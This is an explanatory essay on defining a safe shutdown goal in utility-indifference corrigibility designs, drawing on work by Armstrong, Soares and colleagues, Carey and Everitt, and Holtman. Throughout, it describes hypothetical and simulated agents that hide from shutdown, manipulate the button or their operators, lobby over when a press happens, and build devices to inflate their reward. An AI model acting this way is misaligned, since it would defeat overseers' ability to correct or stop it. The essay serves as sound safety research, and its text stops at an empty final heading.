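# Specifying a safe shutdown goal in utility indifference designs

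## What is the shutdown goal, and why might an instant halt not be enough?

Utility indifference is a proposed method for building an artificial intelligence (AI) system that people can switch off. Designers give the system a normal goal, which it pursues until someone presses a shutdown button, and a shutdown goal, which it pursues afterward. They also adjust the scoring of the shutdown goal so that the system gains nothing by blocking the button or provoking someone to press it. Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, introduced the idea in 2010, and researchers have since focused mostly on the adjustment.

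Researchers have given much less attention to the shutdown goal itself. "Off" hardly needs explaining for a program that runs on one computer with nothing under way. But a system that is holding a steel beam over a street when the shutdown signal arrives can do harm by stopping, so someone has to specify what it should do first.

### Why an agent would resist shutdown

The theory deals with an idealised agent called an *expected-utility maximiser*. The agent has a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent is meant to bring about. For each available action, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability given that action, then adds up the results. It takes the action with the highest total. Real systems approximate this at best, but the model is precise enough for proofs.

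Nate Soares, then executive director of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated the source of the problem in a talk at Google, published in writing as MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. He used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom's utility function is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. As an invented example, suppose that Mickey will stop the broom with probability 0.2 before it finishes, and that otherwise it succeeds. Carrying on then has an expected utility of 0.8. If hiding from Mickey first would cut the chance of an interruption to 0.01, hiding has an expected utility of 0.99. A broom that maximises expected utility therefore hides, even though its utility function has no term for survival.

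A stop routine in the program does not guarantee shutdown if the agent can rewrite its own code. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on a website where Eliezer Yudkowsky and others wrote about problems in AI alignment, covers this case. An agent that searches for ways to make paperclips, and correctly predicts how the routine will affect future paperclips, will find that it can make more by deleting the routine. So the designers have to work on the agent's goal. If shutting down after the button is pressed scores well on the agent's utility function, the agent has a reason to keep the routine, and even to write one if it is missing.

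In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for a general incentive to resist shutdown needs more premises than its proponents supply. An agent may have many final goals, including respect for human preferences, so even if staying on helps with one of them, what the agent does will depend on what its goals are and how they weigh against each other. He adds that an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss) would ruin many of the goals an agent might have. These are fair objections to a confident prediction that future systems will resist shutdown, but they matter less for the shutdown goal. An agent with no inclination to resist still needs a specification of what to do after the signal, and a builder who cannot tell whether an agent has that inclination has good reason to design against it.

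### The shutdown problem and its five conditions

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the problem its usual form. (The colleagues were Yudkowsky and Armstrong.) They call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, and they chose shutdown as a crude and therefore tractable example. In their model the programmers have written a normal goal, U_N, which is "a first stab" at what they want and may be wrong. The button is there because it may be wrong. The programmers also have a shutdown goal, U_S. The *shutdown problem* is to combine the two into a single utility function U that meets at least five conditions, which the paper calls desiderata:

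1. If someone presses the button, U rewards shutting down.
2. U gives the agent no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or to bring about a press in some other way.
4. The agent builds subagents (other programs, machines or AI systems that it creates or sets running) and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise the agent maximises U_N.

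Nothing on the list requires the shutdown to be harmless. That requirement could only come from the first condition, where "shutting down" means whatever U_S rewards. Most later statements of the problem don't require it either. Thorstad quotes Elliott Thornley's three-part version, in which the agent shuts down after a press, tries neither to prevent nor to cause one, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Carey and Everitt (2023) did add a condition about harm in *Human Control*, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists it among the conditions they added.

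Utility indifference is one attempt to meet conditions 2 and 3. It starts from the obvious way to combine the goals, which is to score outcomes by U_N if nobody presses the button and by U_S if somebody does. With this scoring alone, an agent that expects 100 from carrying on and 10 from shutting down gains by keeping people away from the button. If the figures are reversed, it gains from a press, and Soares and colleagues point out that an agent unable to reach its own button might then do something harmful on purpose to make the programmers press it. Utility indifference adds a *correction term*, f, to the shutdown score, raising or lowering it until the agent expects the same score whether or not the button is pressed. The correction does not vary with what the agent does after the press, so from then on U_S alone determines its behaviour. What happens to half-finished work therefore depends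 on what the designers put into U_S.

### From a detonator to a shutdown goal

The first version of utility indifference had no shutdown goal. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose motivations nobody fully understands and a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the slightest hint that it is turning against humanity. A very capable AI could respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to the explosion. He picks a chance event with two possible results, such as a quantum measurement, and arranges for one result to set off the explosives with very high probability. He then shifts the utility of every world containing that result by the amount that makes the AI's expected utility the same under both results. The method is attractive because it requires only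 access to the utility function and the ability to change it, not a better understanding of the AI's goals.

This construction contains only one utility function, the AI's own, with a shift in part of it. A second would have no effect, because a destroyed AI takes no further actions. Armstrong therefore has no reason to ask how the AI should stop or in what state it should leave its work. In his scenario, a half-finished job matters little compared with the danger of a superintelligence that has turned on humanity.

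In the 2015 paper the agent carries out the shutdown itself, and so it needs a goal that rewards doing so. The model has three steps. The agent takes a first action, a₁. The programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Then it takes a final action, a₂. Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers have defined a predicate, Sh, which is true of exactly those final actions that count as a shutdown. After a press, the shutdown goal has two possible values:

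U_S = c_high if Sh(a₂) is true, and U_S = c_low if it is false, where c_high is greater than c_low.

Shutdown is thus a yes-or-no property of the agent's last action. If cutting the power with a load in the air and cutting it with the load on the ground both count as shutdowns, both earn c_high, and the agent has no reason to choose one over the other. The formula does not include the first action, so work already under way does not affect the score. The agent also has only one action left after the button press, so the model cannot represent a shutdown procedure that takes several steps.

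Soares and colleagues deliberately chose the two-valued goal to make the difficulties of mixing two goals easier to see. They drop it in the next part of the paper, where U_S may also depend on the first action. They need this change because an agent might use its first action to build a successor that nobody can shut down, and a goal that depends only on whether the original hardware is off would not count that as a failure. But U_S is then an arbitrary function that someone still has to specify. In their fourth footnote, they call the assumption that programmers have a specification of it unrealistic, and write that "adequately defining safe shutdown behavior is a difficult problem in its own right". They also stress that they do not expect to fit real agents with literal shutdown buttons. They wanted a small formal model of corrigibility, and an unspecified U_S was enough for that.

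Yudkowsky (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, later made the division of the task into two parts explicit. The first part is to find a utility function that really does mean a safe suspension. The second, which Arbital calls the *switch problem*, is to get an agent to change goals when a button is pressed without trying to control the button. The definition of the switch problem assumes that a satisfactory shutdown function is already available. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), a formal study of whether agents that do not resist shutdown stay that way in new settings, makes a similar assumption. Its definition can cover harmless shutdown, but only if the user counts as "safe" exactly those states in which the agent shuts down harmlessly, so the user must already know which states those are.

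### The building site

Near the end of *Corrigibility*, Soares and colleagues return to the shutdown goal, which they had left unspecified. In their easy case, an agent runs on a single computer and has not yet interacted much with the outside world, so it needs to do little more than save its state to disk and turn off the power. The choice is harder if the agent has begun to put up a building. Giving up control of all its heavy machinery the moment the signal arrives might endanger people nearby, but taking down everything it has started to build would keep parts of the agent running for hours or days.

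The word "shutdown" covers at least four different things here, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

An *instant halt* means that the agent stops all action as soon as the signal arrives, even mid-task. A crane arm on the site stops where it is, unless it needs continuous control to hold its load, in which case the arm does not stay in place. This is close to the basic version of the goal in Arbital's *Shutdown utility function*, which should lead an agent to switch itself off and do nothing else. Because a rock would otherwise meet this standard, the article adds that the function must have this effect in a generally intelligent agent, one that would make paperclips if its designers had given it a paperclip goal instead.

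In *suspension to disk*, the agent writes its working state to storage before the power goes off, so that people can examine it or restart it. This helps the programmers, who presumably pressed the button because they wanted to find out what had gone wrong, but it does not affect the crane.

A *wind-down* is a limited sequence of further actions that leaves ongoing work in a safe condition before the agent switches off. For example, a crane lowers its load, a mixer empties, or a barrier closes across a pit. Ordinary computers have long done this on a small scale. According to Apple's *Shutdown Manager*, documentation for Macintosh programmers, an application that called the shutdown procedures directly would terminate all open programs before they could save their work, and drivers for some early hard disks usually had to park the drive heads in a safe zone before the power went off. Parking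 the heads was easy to specify because the engineers knew where the safe zone was.

An *abort* goes further than a wind-down by also cancelling or undoing the effects of plans already under way, for example by dismantling the half-built walls. Arbital describes an "abort utility function" that would reward the safe, low-impact cancellation of all the agent's previous plans and actions, perhaps together with a suspension to disk that preserves the log files. The article presents an abort as more desirable than plain shutdown but harder to specify, and recommends working on plain shutdown first.

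Soares and colleagues ask only about the two extremes, the instant halt and the full abort. A site manager would probably want the wind-down instead, but it is difficult to specify which parts of the work are dangerous to leave unfinished. A bare wall with no roof can wait for months, but a wall that depends on temporary props may not last the night, and the agent may be the only party that knows which kind it is. In their one remark on this middle ground, Soares and colleagues say they think any policy that requires the agent to dispose of dangerous materials is open to *perverse instantiation*, Nick Bostrom's term for an outcome that meets the letter of a goal but defeats its purpose.

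Unlike an instant halt, a wind-down leaves the agent in charge of the machinery for some time after people press the button. This is a risk because they press it when they suspect that something is wrong with the agent. Utility indifference partly addresses this risk, since the press switches the agent from its normal goal, U_N, to the shutdown goal, U_S. The switch removes the fault if it lay in U_N, but the fault may lie elsewhere. For example, an agent that has mistaken a gas main for a water pipe will still believe it is a water pipe during the wind-down.

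The choice between an instant halt and a wind-down depends on why someone presses the button. Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to circumstances, because different shutdown behaviours may be desirable in different ones, and focuses on circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. In those, an instant halt seems right, as with Armstrong's detonator, and almost anyone would accept a dropped load. But people will presumably also use a working off-switch for lesser reasons, such as a cost overrun or a scheduling bug, and then the dropped load may be worse than the problem that prompted the shutdown. A design with one button and one shutdown goal has to handle both kinds of case. Designers could fit two buttons, but the one for ordinary use would still need to trigger a wind-down.

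The shutdown goal also has to specify what must stop. Carey and Everitt model shutdown as an event separate from the agent's decision to obey. In their model, the event occurs only if any subagents have shut down too. On a site where the machines run on software that the agent wrote, the main computer can shut off while the excavators keep digging. Instantly halting only the agent would then make things worse, because it would remove the one system that could have sent the excavators a stop command.

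### Why shutdown looked easier than values

The reason to have a button at all is that U_N is hard to get right. The *value specification problem* is the difficulty of writing down what people want completely enough for a capable optimiser to pursue it safely. In Soares's talk, the broom's utility function has one entry. Mickey's own would also give minus 10 for a flooded workshop, plus 0.2 if the result is funny and minus a million if somebody dies, along with a great many other entries. A strong optimiser whose utility function lacks some of these entries will sacrifice whatever they would have protected whenever that raises its score a little.

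Shutdown seemed to offer a way around this. If people can stop a system and repair it, its goal need not be right the first time. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* places the shutdown problem under error tolerance, the study of agents that stay open to correction when their designers have made mistakes, and keeps value specification as a separate branch of research. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly presents corrigibility as an alternative to encoding all of human morality. The talk contrasts Mickey's endless list with a suspend function that has two entries, 1 if suspended and 0 otherwise, though Soares warns that loopholes in the word "suspended" could spoil it.

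Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, rely on the contrast more heavily than anyone else here, since they propose to make shutdown an AI's only final goal. They hold that shutdown is a safe goal, because an AI that has shut down has stopped acting, and that it is easy to articulate, especially compared with a goal like human flourishing. One definition they suggest is that the AI's use of computing power falls below a threshold, which a designer could measure without taking a view on what people value. This may well be an adequate description of the AI's own state, but on the building site the AI can drop below the threshold just as the beam starts to fall, and the beam will keep falling after the AI has shut down.

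The obvious repair is to require that shutdown do no harm. Carey and Everitt formalize a version of this by calling an agent *cautious* if people can always shut it down without a loss, written as E[U | shutdown] ≥ 0, where zero is a neutral level. They added the condition because an agent could otherwise make itself so indispensable that shutting it down would do serious damage, and a sensible overseer would then never give the order. The condition closes this loophole, but U is the human's utility function, which nobody knows how to specify completely. Carey and Everitt describe caution as a value-laden concept, and say that the use of their algorithm depends on whether people can approximate such concepts in practice.

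An approximate shutdown goal might be enough, but it is harder to write for a general-purpose agent than for a building site. A competent foreman can write a decent stopping procedure without settling what human flourishing is, because the site has a limited number of hazards and the trade knows most of them. A general-purpose agent's shutdown goal has to work in whatever situation the agent has got itself into when someone presses the button, including situations its designers never imagined. A maximiser will also look for whatever scores highest under the definition, rather than for what its designers meant. If the normal goal, U_N, is wrong, people can press the button, but that makes the agent pursue the shutdown goal, U_S, so the button can't protect them from a mistake in U_S.

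The hope behind shutdown therefore depends on whether anyone can define a safe way of stopping that is narrower than a full account of what people value, but still good enough to give to a capable optimiser. The mathematics of indifference leaves this question open.

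## What does utility indifference do to the shutdown goal?

After someone presses the shutdown button, an agent with utility indifference acts only on its shutdown goal, U_S. Before then, it gives U_S no weight, so it will not use any time or materials to make a later shutdown safe. Soares and colleagues proved both results for their 2015 design. Several other designs try to make the agent prepare for shutdown without giving it a reason to interfere with the button. They differ mainly in how much weight they give U_S while the agent is still working.

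### The correction term

In the three-step model, the agent takes an action a₁, makes an observation o, and then takes an action a₂. From o, the agent learns whether the programmers have pressed the button. Press is the set of observations that mean they have. The probability of a press may depend on a₁, for example because the agent has used a₁ to mislead the programmers or to lock the door to the control room. The agent chooses the a₂ with the highest utility, given a₁ and o. It chooses the a₁ with the highest expected utility, knowing how it will later choose a₂.

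To remove the agent's interest in the button by choosing a score for shutting down, designers would need one that is neither so low that the agent resists a press nor so high that it seeks one. In the simplest case that Soares and colleagues consider, the right score is the most that the normal goal, U_N, could yield without a press. But the designers would need to know that figure before starting the agent, and it would change as the agent worked. For example, an agent that starts out balanced and then wins the lottery has more to lose from a press.

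The 2015 design therefore makes the agent work out the balance itself. The combined utility function is:

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if o is not in Press

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if o is in Press

The correction term, f, is:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

Here E stands for an expected value, the vertical bar means "given that", and the action after the semicolon is the one the agent has taken. The first term of f is the normal score the agent expects if it takes a₁ and nobody presses the button. Adding this makes up for what the agent loses through a press. The second term is the shutdown score it expects if it takes a₁ and somebody does press. Subtracting this removes what the agent would have gained from a press. If the agent expects 100 from carrying on and 10 from shutting down, f is 90, and a press leaves it with 10 + 90 = 100.

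The term f varies only with a₁, so it is fixed by the time the agent chooses a₂. It then raises or lowers the utility of every option equally and therefore cannot change which option is best. This is why the definition is not circular, even though f depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains f.

### After a press, only U_S counts

The same observation proves the paper's Theorem 3, which states that an agent that observes a press chooses a₂ exactly as if U_S were its only goal. The designers wanted this, since a press is supposed to lead to shutdown. It also means that every error in U_S affects the agent's behavior, because nothing else in the design restrains the agent.

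Suppose that U_N includes a heavy penalty for injuring people, and that the designers left it out of U_S because they assumed that an agent that was shutting down could not injure anyone. Pressing the button then removes the penalty. An agent operating a crane, which has carried beams carefully all day, has no reason to be careful with the beam it is carrying when the button is pressed. The designers could copy the penalty into U_S, but they installed the button because they did not fully trust U_N, and the penalty may be one of the parts they got wrong.

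Since f subtracts whatever the agent expects under U_S, the designers do not have to put the two goals on the same scale. They could double every number in U_S, or add a million to each, without changing the agent's behaviour. For the same reason, they cannot make the agent take a future shutdown more seriously by raising the penalties for a bad one.

### Before a press, U_S cancels out

Take any first action a₁. If nobody presses the button, the agent expects E[U_N | no press; a₁]. If somebody does, it expects E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁). Writing out f makes the two U_S terms cancel, which leaves E[U_N | no press; a₁] again. The two cases are worth the same, so the probability of a press drops out as well:

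E[U; a₁] = E[U_N | no press; a₁]

It follows directly that the agent prefers whichever first action has the higher expected U_N given no press, and that it will not accept any loss of U_N, however small, to change the chance of a press (Theorem 4). Put another way, until the agent observes the button, it behaves exactly like a U_N-maximiser that believes nobody will press the button (Theorem 5).

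An agent with that belief has no reason to prepare for a press. By Theorem 6, if one action is even slightly better than another under U_N, the agent takes it, no matter how much worse it is under U_S. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a construction project in which the agent writes the control software for the heavy machinery. In a version with invented figures, the agent can write software A, which has no safe stop, or software B, which brings the machines to a safe halt. A scores 100 under U_N if nobody presses the button, but −1000 under U_S if somebody does, because the machines keep running. B scores 99 under U_N, because the extra code takes a little time to write, and 0 under U_S after a press.

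| | Software A (no safe stop) | Software B (safe stop) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal score, no press (U_N) | 100 | 99 |
| Shutdown score after a press (U_S) | −1000 | 0 |
| Correction term (f) | 1100 | 99 |
| Corrected score after a press | 100 | 99 |
| Expected utility with the correction, at any chance of a press | 100 | 99 |
| Expected utility without the correction, at a 50% chance of a press | −450 | 49.5 |

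With the correction, the agent picks A because it expects to receive 1100 units of utility if the button is pressed. This fully offsets the damage, which it could have prevented by giving up 1 unit. Without the correction, it picks B, as it would whenever the chance of a press was above about one in a thousand.

Designers still have reason to include the correction. An uncorrected agent running B expects a utility of 99 if nobody presses the button and 0 if somebody does, so it has good reason to guard the button. If it could lock the button away at a loss of 5, it would do better still to install A and lock the button, for a certain 95. An uncorrected agent prepares for a stop only if it cannot prevent one at a small loss of utility.

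In the corrected design, the problem appears after the button is pressed. The agent that installed A now cares only about U_S and has every reason to halt the machines, but it has no software to halt them. A safe wind-down depends largely on things that must be in place beforehand, such as stop commands, backup power or temporary props. The agent will have some of these anyway, because they are worth having under U_N. A crane that can set its load down gently, for example, is useful on any working day. But the agent will lack equipment that is useful only in a shutdown, which a site inspector would probably ask about first.

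Soares and colleagues treat the problem as a conflict between two of their conditions, not a mistake in the formula. Their fifth condition requires the agent to behave like a true U_N-maximiser, which would choose A, until somebody presses the button. Their fourth requires it to build only subagents that obey shutdown commands. The two conflict whenever obedience reduces U_N. Soares and colleagues leave open how much time and effort the agent should devote to staying stoppable, but they reject "at all costs", since an agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

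The first version of the method has a related flaw, which Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein found, according to Arbital. Armstrong's 2010 offset also subtracts the value the agent could get under the goal it switches to. If the agent recalculates the offset as it goes along and counts the future values in its plans, any action that ruins the shutdown goal also increases the compensation. If it does not count them, it will disapprove of its own future decisions, because it will later use a different offset. The moral in Arbital's article is "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function." An agent of the first kind that can rewrite its own code has no reason to keep its shutdown function.

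Because the agent assumes that no press will come, it can also gain by "managing the news", or arranging for a press to follow any bad outcome. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss worth 10 under U_N for heads and 0 for tails. Watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. But if the agent first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, then "no press" implies heads, and the expected utility rises to 10. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, reproduced this in a simulated car factory, where an agent with a version of the 2015 correction took a double-or-nothing bet on its output even with a 30% chance of winning. Such an agent causes its own shutdown just after its gambles fail, so the shutdown goal has to deal with the results.

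### Giving the shutdown goal a fixed weight

A simple way to make U_S count beforehand is to give each goal a fixed share in the agent's calculation, whatever the real chance of a press. In the version that Arbital describes, the agent scores an action as:

0.75 × E[U_N | no press] + 0.25 × E[U_S | press]

Software A now scores 75 − 250 = −175 and software B scores 74.25, so the agent installs B, which has the safe stop. The agent also gains nothing merely by making a press more or less likely, because the shares stay fixed.

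The agent can still manage the news by tying the button to an outcome it wants to avoid. Arbital gives the example of an asteroid that has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. "No press" now implies that the asteroid has missed, and the agent always gives the no-press case three quarters of the weight. It therefore acts as if its commitment had cut the chance of an impact to 25%. By the same reasoning, it would buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket lost, and act as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

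With a fixed weight, the designers must also decide how U_S compares with U_N, which the correction term had made unnecessary. This matters because the size of the penalties in U_S determines how much ordinary value the agent will give up to avoid them. If the designers had scored the unsafe stop at −2 instead of −1000, software A would total 74.5 and beat B's 74.25. Even if U_S ranks every way of stopping correctly, the agent can choose badly when the penalties are too small, and it may spend most of its effort preparing to stop when they are too large.

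Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered replacing the arbitrary 25% with the true probability of a press. The agent would treat that probability as fixed while choosing, and would look for an action that made the real probability match it. Arbital's article points out that there may be no such action. If the agent assumes a 10% chance of a press, its best choice is to have the button pressed if the asteroid hits, but this makes the real chance of a press 99%. If it then assumes 99%, its best choice is to have the button pressed only if the asteroid misses, which lowers the real chance to 1%, and the cycle repeats endlessly.

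### Causal indifference

Olah and Taylor's actual proposal changes what "given a press" means. An agent that learns that somebody has pressed the button can draw conclusions about why, and this is what makes the asteroid trick work. The proposal has the agent ask instead what would happen if something outside its plans simply set the button to one position or the other, without regard to the usual causes. The notation for this is do(press), from Judea Pearl's work on causation. Carey and Everitt call the resulting method *causal indifference*, credit it to Taylor, and write it as a search for the policy that maximises:

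E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

Under causal indifference, a promise to press the button after an asteroid impact achieves nothing, because fixing the button's state doesn't change the asteroid's 99% chance of hitting. The shutdown goal does affect the agent's choices before the press. Software A scores 100 − 1000 = −900 and software B scores 99 + 0 = 99, so the agent chooses B, which stops safely. The agent also has no incentive to influence the button. This makes causal indifference the most direct answer to Theorem 6. However, Arbital's article raises the suspicion that such an agent might misbehave because it ignores real correlations between the button and the rest of the world, and so gives the actual world a probability of zero or close to it.

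Carey and Everitt also work out what would have to be true for each method to keep a person in control. For ordinary utility indifference, their Proposition 16 needs four conditions:

1. Whenever the agent's early decisions are the best ones for U_N on the assumption of no shutdown request, the person stays vigilant, meaning that they ask for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse for them.
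2. After any such early decisions, the agent still has some way to shut itself and its subagents down in every case where a request actually comes.
3. Whatever the agent does, there is some chance of a request to shut down and some chance of no request.
4. Whatever the agent does, it stays cautious, so that people can shut it down without an expected loss.

If all four hold, for some size of penalty the method produces an agent that preserves vigilance, obeys the requests it receives and does no net harm by stopping. The shutdown goal is U_S = −k[S ≠ 0], where the bracket equals 1 if the agent or any subagent is still running and 0 if everything is off. This goal gives a penalty of k for not being off, and scores a careful stop the same as a careless one.

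The result therefore does not show that such a simple goal makes stopping safe, because Condition 4 already assumes this for every policy the agent might follow, including one that leaves a loaded crane hanging over a street. Condition 2 also assumes that the agent will not have chosen something like software A. These are the two things a designer would most want the shutdown goal to ensure.

For causal indifference, Carey and Everitt's Proposition 17 replaces condition 2 with the much weaker condition that some obedient policy exists. The agent then has a reason to choose that policy, so it avoids building subagents that it cannot stop. The proposition still assumes that the policies the method selects preserve vigilance and are safe to interrupt. A third program, software C, shows why this assumption matters. C cuts the power to every machine at once, including any that are holding up a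 load. It is quicker to write than B, so it scores 99.5 under U_N. If U_S only penalizes not being off, C scores 99.5 and B scores 99, so the agent picks C. If U_S also subtracts 1000 for dropped loads, C falls to −900.5 and the agent picks B. Letting U_S count before the press improves the preparations only as far as U_S scores good stops above bad ones.

Carey and Everitt add an example in which both methods fail. An AI system can manipulate its human operator, and its normal goal rewards doing so. The operator would prefer a shutdown half of the time but may not ask for one after being manipulated. Neither method gives the system a reason to manipulate the operator to influence whether the button is pressed, but in this example neither stops it from manipulating for other reasons. The operator's expected utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the system had shut down. Under causal indifference,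 a large enough penalty for manipulation in U_S would change the outcome, but the designers would first have to define manipulation. Under ordinary utility indifference, the penalty would cancel out before the button press, along with the rest of U_S.

### Armstrong's later versions

Soares and colleagues mention a then-unpublished version by Armstrong that keeps the agent from neglecting safe stops but makes it act as if it had false beliefs, so it takes bad gambles. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke later set out a family of methods that handle the goal after the switch in quite different ways.

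One of them, for what they call a *seamless transition*, keeps the new goal out of the agent's earlier decisions on purpose. Their example is a robot at a concert venue. At the door, it gives wristbands to people who are old enough to drink, and later it works at the bar and serves anyone with a wristband. If one reward covers both jobs, the robot does best by giving everybody a wristband, because it can then sell more drinks. This earns it an expected 0.99, compared with about 0.50 for judging people by how old they look. To prevent this, Armstrong and O'Rourke give the robot a corrective reward just after it changes jobs:

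C = V*(R) − V(R′)

From the robot's position at that moment, V*(R) is the most it could still have expected under the old reward R, and V(R′) is what it expects under the new reward R′. The structure and effect are the same as for f. The robot acts only on R until the change and only on R′ afterwards.

This is the right result at the concert, where the robot should not prepare for the second job. On a building site, however, the designers want the agent to use its time under U_N to make sure it will later have what it needs to pursue U_S. A correction that rules out handing wristbands to children also rules out writing the safe stop.

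A small change would give U_S some weight before the switch. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent could delete its corrective reward without expecting to gain or lose anything, so it has no reason to protect that reward. They suggest subtracting only (1 − ε) times the new reward, for some small positive ε, which gives U_S a weight of ε before the switch. If the switch is certain to come, software A is worth 100 − 1000ε and software B is worth 99, so the agent installs the safe stop as soon as ε exceeds 0.001. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose ε to make the correction more stable, not to encourage preparation, and they expect the agent to behave otherwise much as before. A larger ε would lead to more preparation, but it would also make the agent care more about when the switch comes.

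Another method in the same paper, the *causal counterfactual*, gives both goals weight from the start. It ties each goal to an event whose probability the agent cannot affect. In the concert example, the venue's staff check one customer in a hundred at random, and the robot's reward for serving drinks depends only on what those checks find. For a shutdown button, the designers would need an event that leads to a press whatever the agent does. U_S would then have weight from the start, and the agent could not change it. But the definition requires that the agent be unable to prevent the press once that event has occurred. If the agent could always block the button, which is the case the designers were worried about, no such event would exist.

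### Holtman's design

Holtman uses many time steps instead of three, and both proves results about each formula and tests it in the simulated factory. The factory's agent earns 2 for every petrol car until people press a button to end petrol production. After that, it loses 2 for each one. It earns 1 for every electric car both before and after the press. If the agent doesn't interfere, people press the button at the end of the sixth step, but it can divert some of its capacity to lobbying for an earlier or later press. The shutdown goal is only to stop making petrol cars, so the agent still needs working equipment after the press to make electric ones.

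Without a correction, the agent lobbies to delay the press. Holtman's correction, like the others, gives the agent the value it could still have obtained under the normal goal minus the value it can obtain under the shutdown goal. He computes both from the state of the world at the moment of the press, without using the probability of a press. The 2015 term, by contrast, is conditioned on no press. The factory's agent can predict the press with certainty, so that condition has probability zero and the term is undefined. When Holtman substituted zero for the missing value, the agent lobbied. With his own correction, it built petrol cars for six steps, accepted the press and switched to electric ones.

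His correction does not by itself make the agent prepare for the button press. In one test, a physical process would disable electric-car production at the tenth step unless the agent gave up a single car early on to prevent it. The uncorrected agent gave up the car, but the corrected agent did not, and after the press it built electric cars for three steps and then stood idle. In another test, the corrected agent could predict exactly when the press would come, yet it halted production just beforehand to improve the petrol line and never used the improvement.

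To fix this, Holtman adds a minimum requirement to the normal goal. At each step before the press, the agent checks how well an agent with only the shutdown goal could do from the current state. If the result is below a threshold, which he sets at 5, the agent loses 10,000. With this addition, the agent gave up the one car and kept its electric line. The correction uses an imagined future without a press, and the requirement applies there too, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby. To cover this requirement, Holtman adds a sixth condition to the original five, which is that the agent should maintain whatever sensors and actuators it will need for a minimally successful shutdown.

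U_S therefore counts before the press, but only up to the threshold. With a threshold of −10, software A would incur the penalty and software B would not, so the agent would choose B. If another program earned 99.5 under U_N and −9 under U_S, however, the agent would prefer it to B, because −9 also meets the threshold. Using a threshold may be sensible, since engineers often work to minimum standards and a minimum avoids the endless rechecking that worried Soares and colleagues. But designers would have to specify where "safe enough" begins, on a scale that measures the right things.

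Holtman also tried a leak similar to Armstrong and O'Rourke's ε, multiplying the whole correction by 0.9. The agent then built a second production line that it could stop, rather than an equally expensive one that it could not, but it also spent two steps lobbying for the button to be pressed later. Under the minimum requirement, the agent built the stoppable line without lobbying.

The minus sign in front of the shutdown goal causes a problem here too. The correction subtracts what an agent with only the shutdown goal would achieve. Suppose a device could inspect the agent's hardware, tell whether it held the full combined goal or only the shutdown goal, and sabotage it only in the second case. The real agent could increase its own reward by building this device, because doing so would reduce the amount subtracted. The device would never activate, because the real agent always holds the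 combined goal. In Holtman's simulation, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier button press to collect the reward sooner. Holtman offers a revised correction that uses the same physical agent in both calculations, so that no device could tell the two apart.

Exact indifference also lets small incentives sway the agent. When pressing or disabling the button raised car output by 1%, the agent did so. In a separate test, it gave up its correction term in return for six extra petrol cars. Holtman proposes making tampering harder. For example, the agent might need a steady supply of signed messages from an operations centre to continue with its normal goal, so that a break in the messages would count as a button press.

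Holtman claims, based on mathematical proofs, that his final design meets all six conditions in a large set of non-hostile worlds. His simulations cover only a few toy worlds. To meet the condition on subagents, he relies partly on the assumption that capable agents will usually have reason to keep control over what they build, since their own plans may change. The factory's shutdown goal counts only finished cars, so a subagent that makes only petrol engines can run forever without lowering the score, and none of the agents he tested had a reason to give such a subagent a stop function. The alternative is to penalise unstoppable subagents directly, which requires defining "subagent" and "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible.

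Holtman gives an example of how hard that might be. The agent has founded and subsidised a hobby club where people build petrol engines for the agent's cars. After the button is pressed, the agent will probably end the subsidy, but it is unclear whether it should also close the club or prevent the members from starting another with their own money. He suggests using something like property rights to mark out what belongs to the agent, then defining "stop" as reducing simple physical quantities, such as motion, within those limits. A beam hanging from a stationary crane would score well on that measure, even though it would fall if the cable broke.

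## How can a goal of being switched off cause harm of its own?

An agent whose goal is to be off has to pursue that goal while it is still running. What it does in that time depends on exactly how its designers worded the shutdown goal, U_S. Several wordings that sound harmless would give a capable agent a reason to do damage before it shuts down.

Arbital's article on shutdown utility functions requires that the goal make a generally intelligent agent simply switch itself off. It also requires the goal to be *omni-safe*, meaning that the agent would still shut down safely if it could bring about any outcome just by choosing it. No real agent has that much power, but imagining one forces the designers to examine the goal alone, without assuming that the agent would be unable to black out a city. They have to check that U_S scores an ordinary shutdown higher than a blackout, because if the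 two tie, the agent may choose either.

Goldstein and Robinson suggest defining shutdown as computing power usage falling below a threshold. This definition does not pass this test, because a fire in the data centre brings usage below the threshold just as an orderly shutdown does. They rely instead on shutdown being easy to achieve, so that an AI does not need dangerous methods. This is often reasonable, since pressing a button takes less effort than starting a fire, but it depends on the agent's surroundings, which the designers of a general-purpose agent cannot know in advance.

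### Giving every outcome the same score

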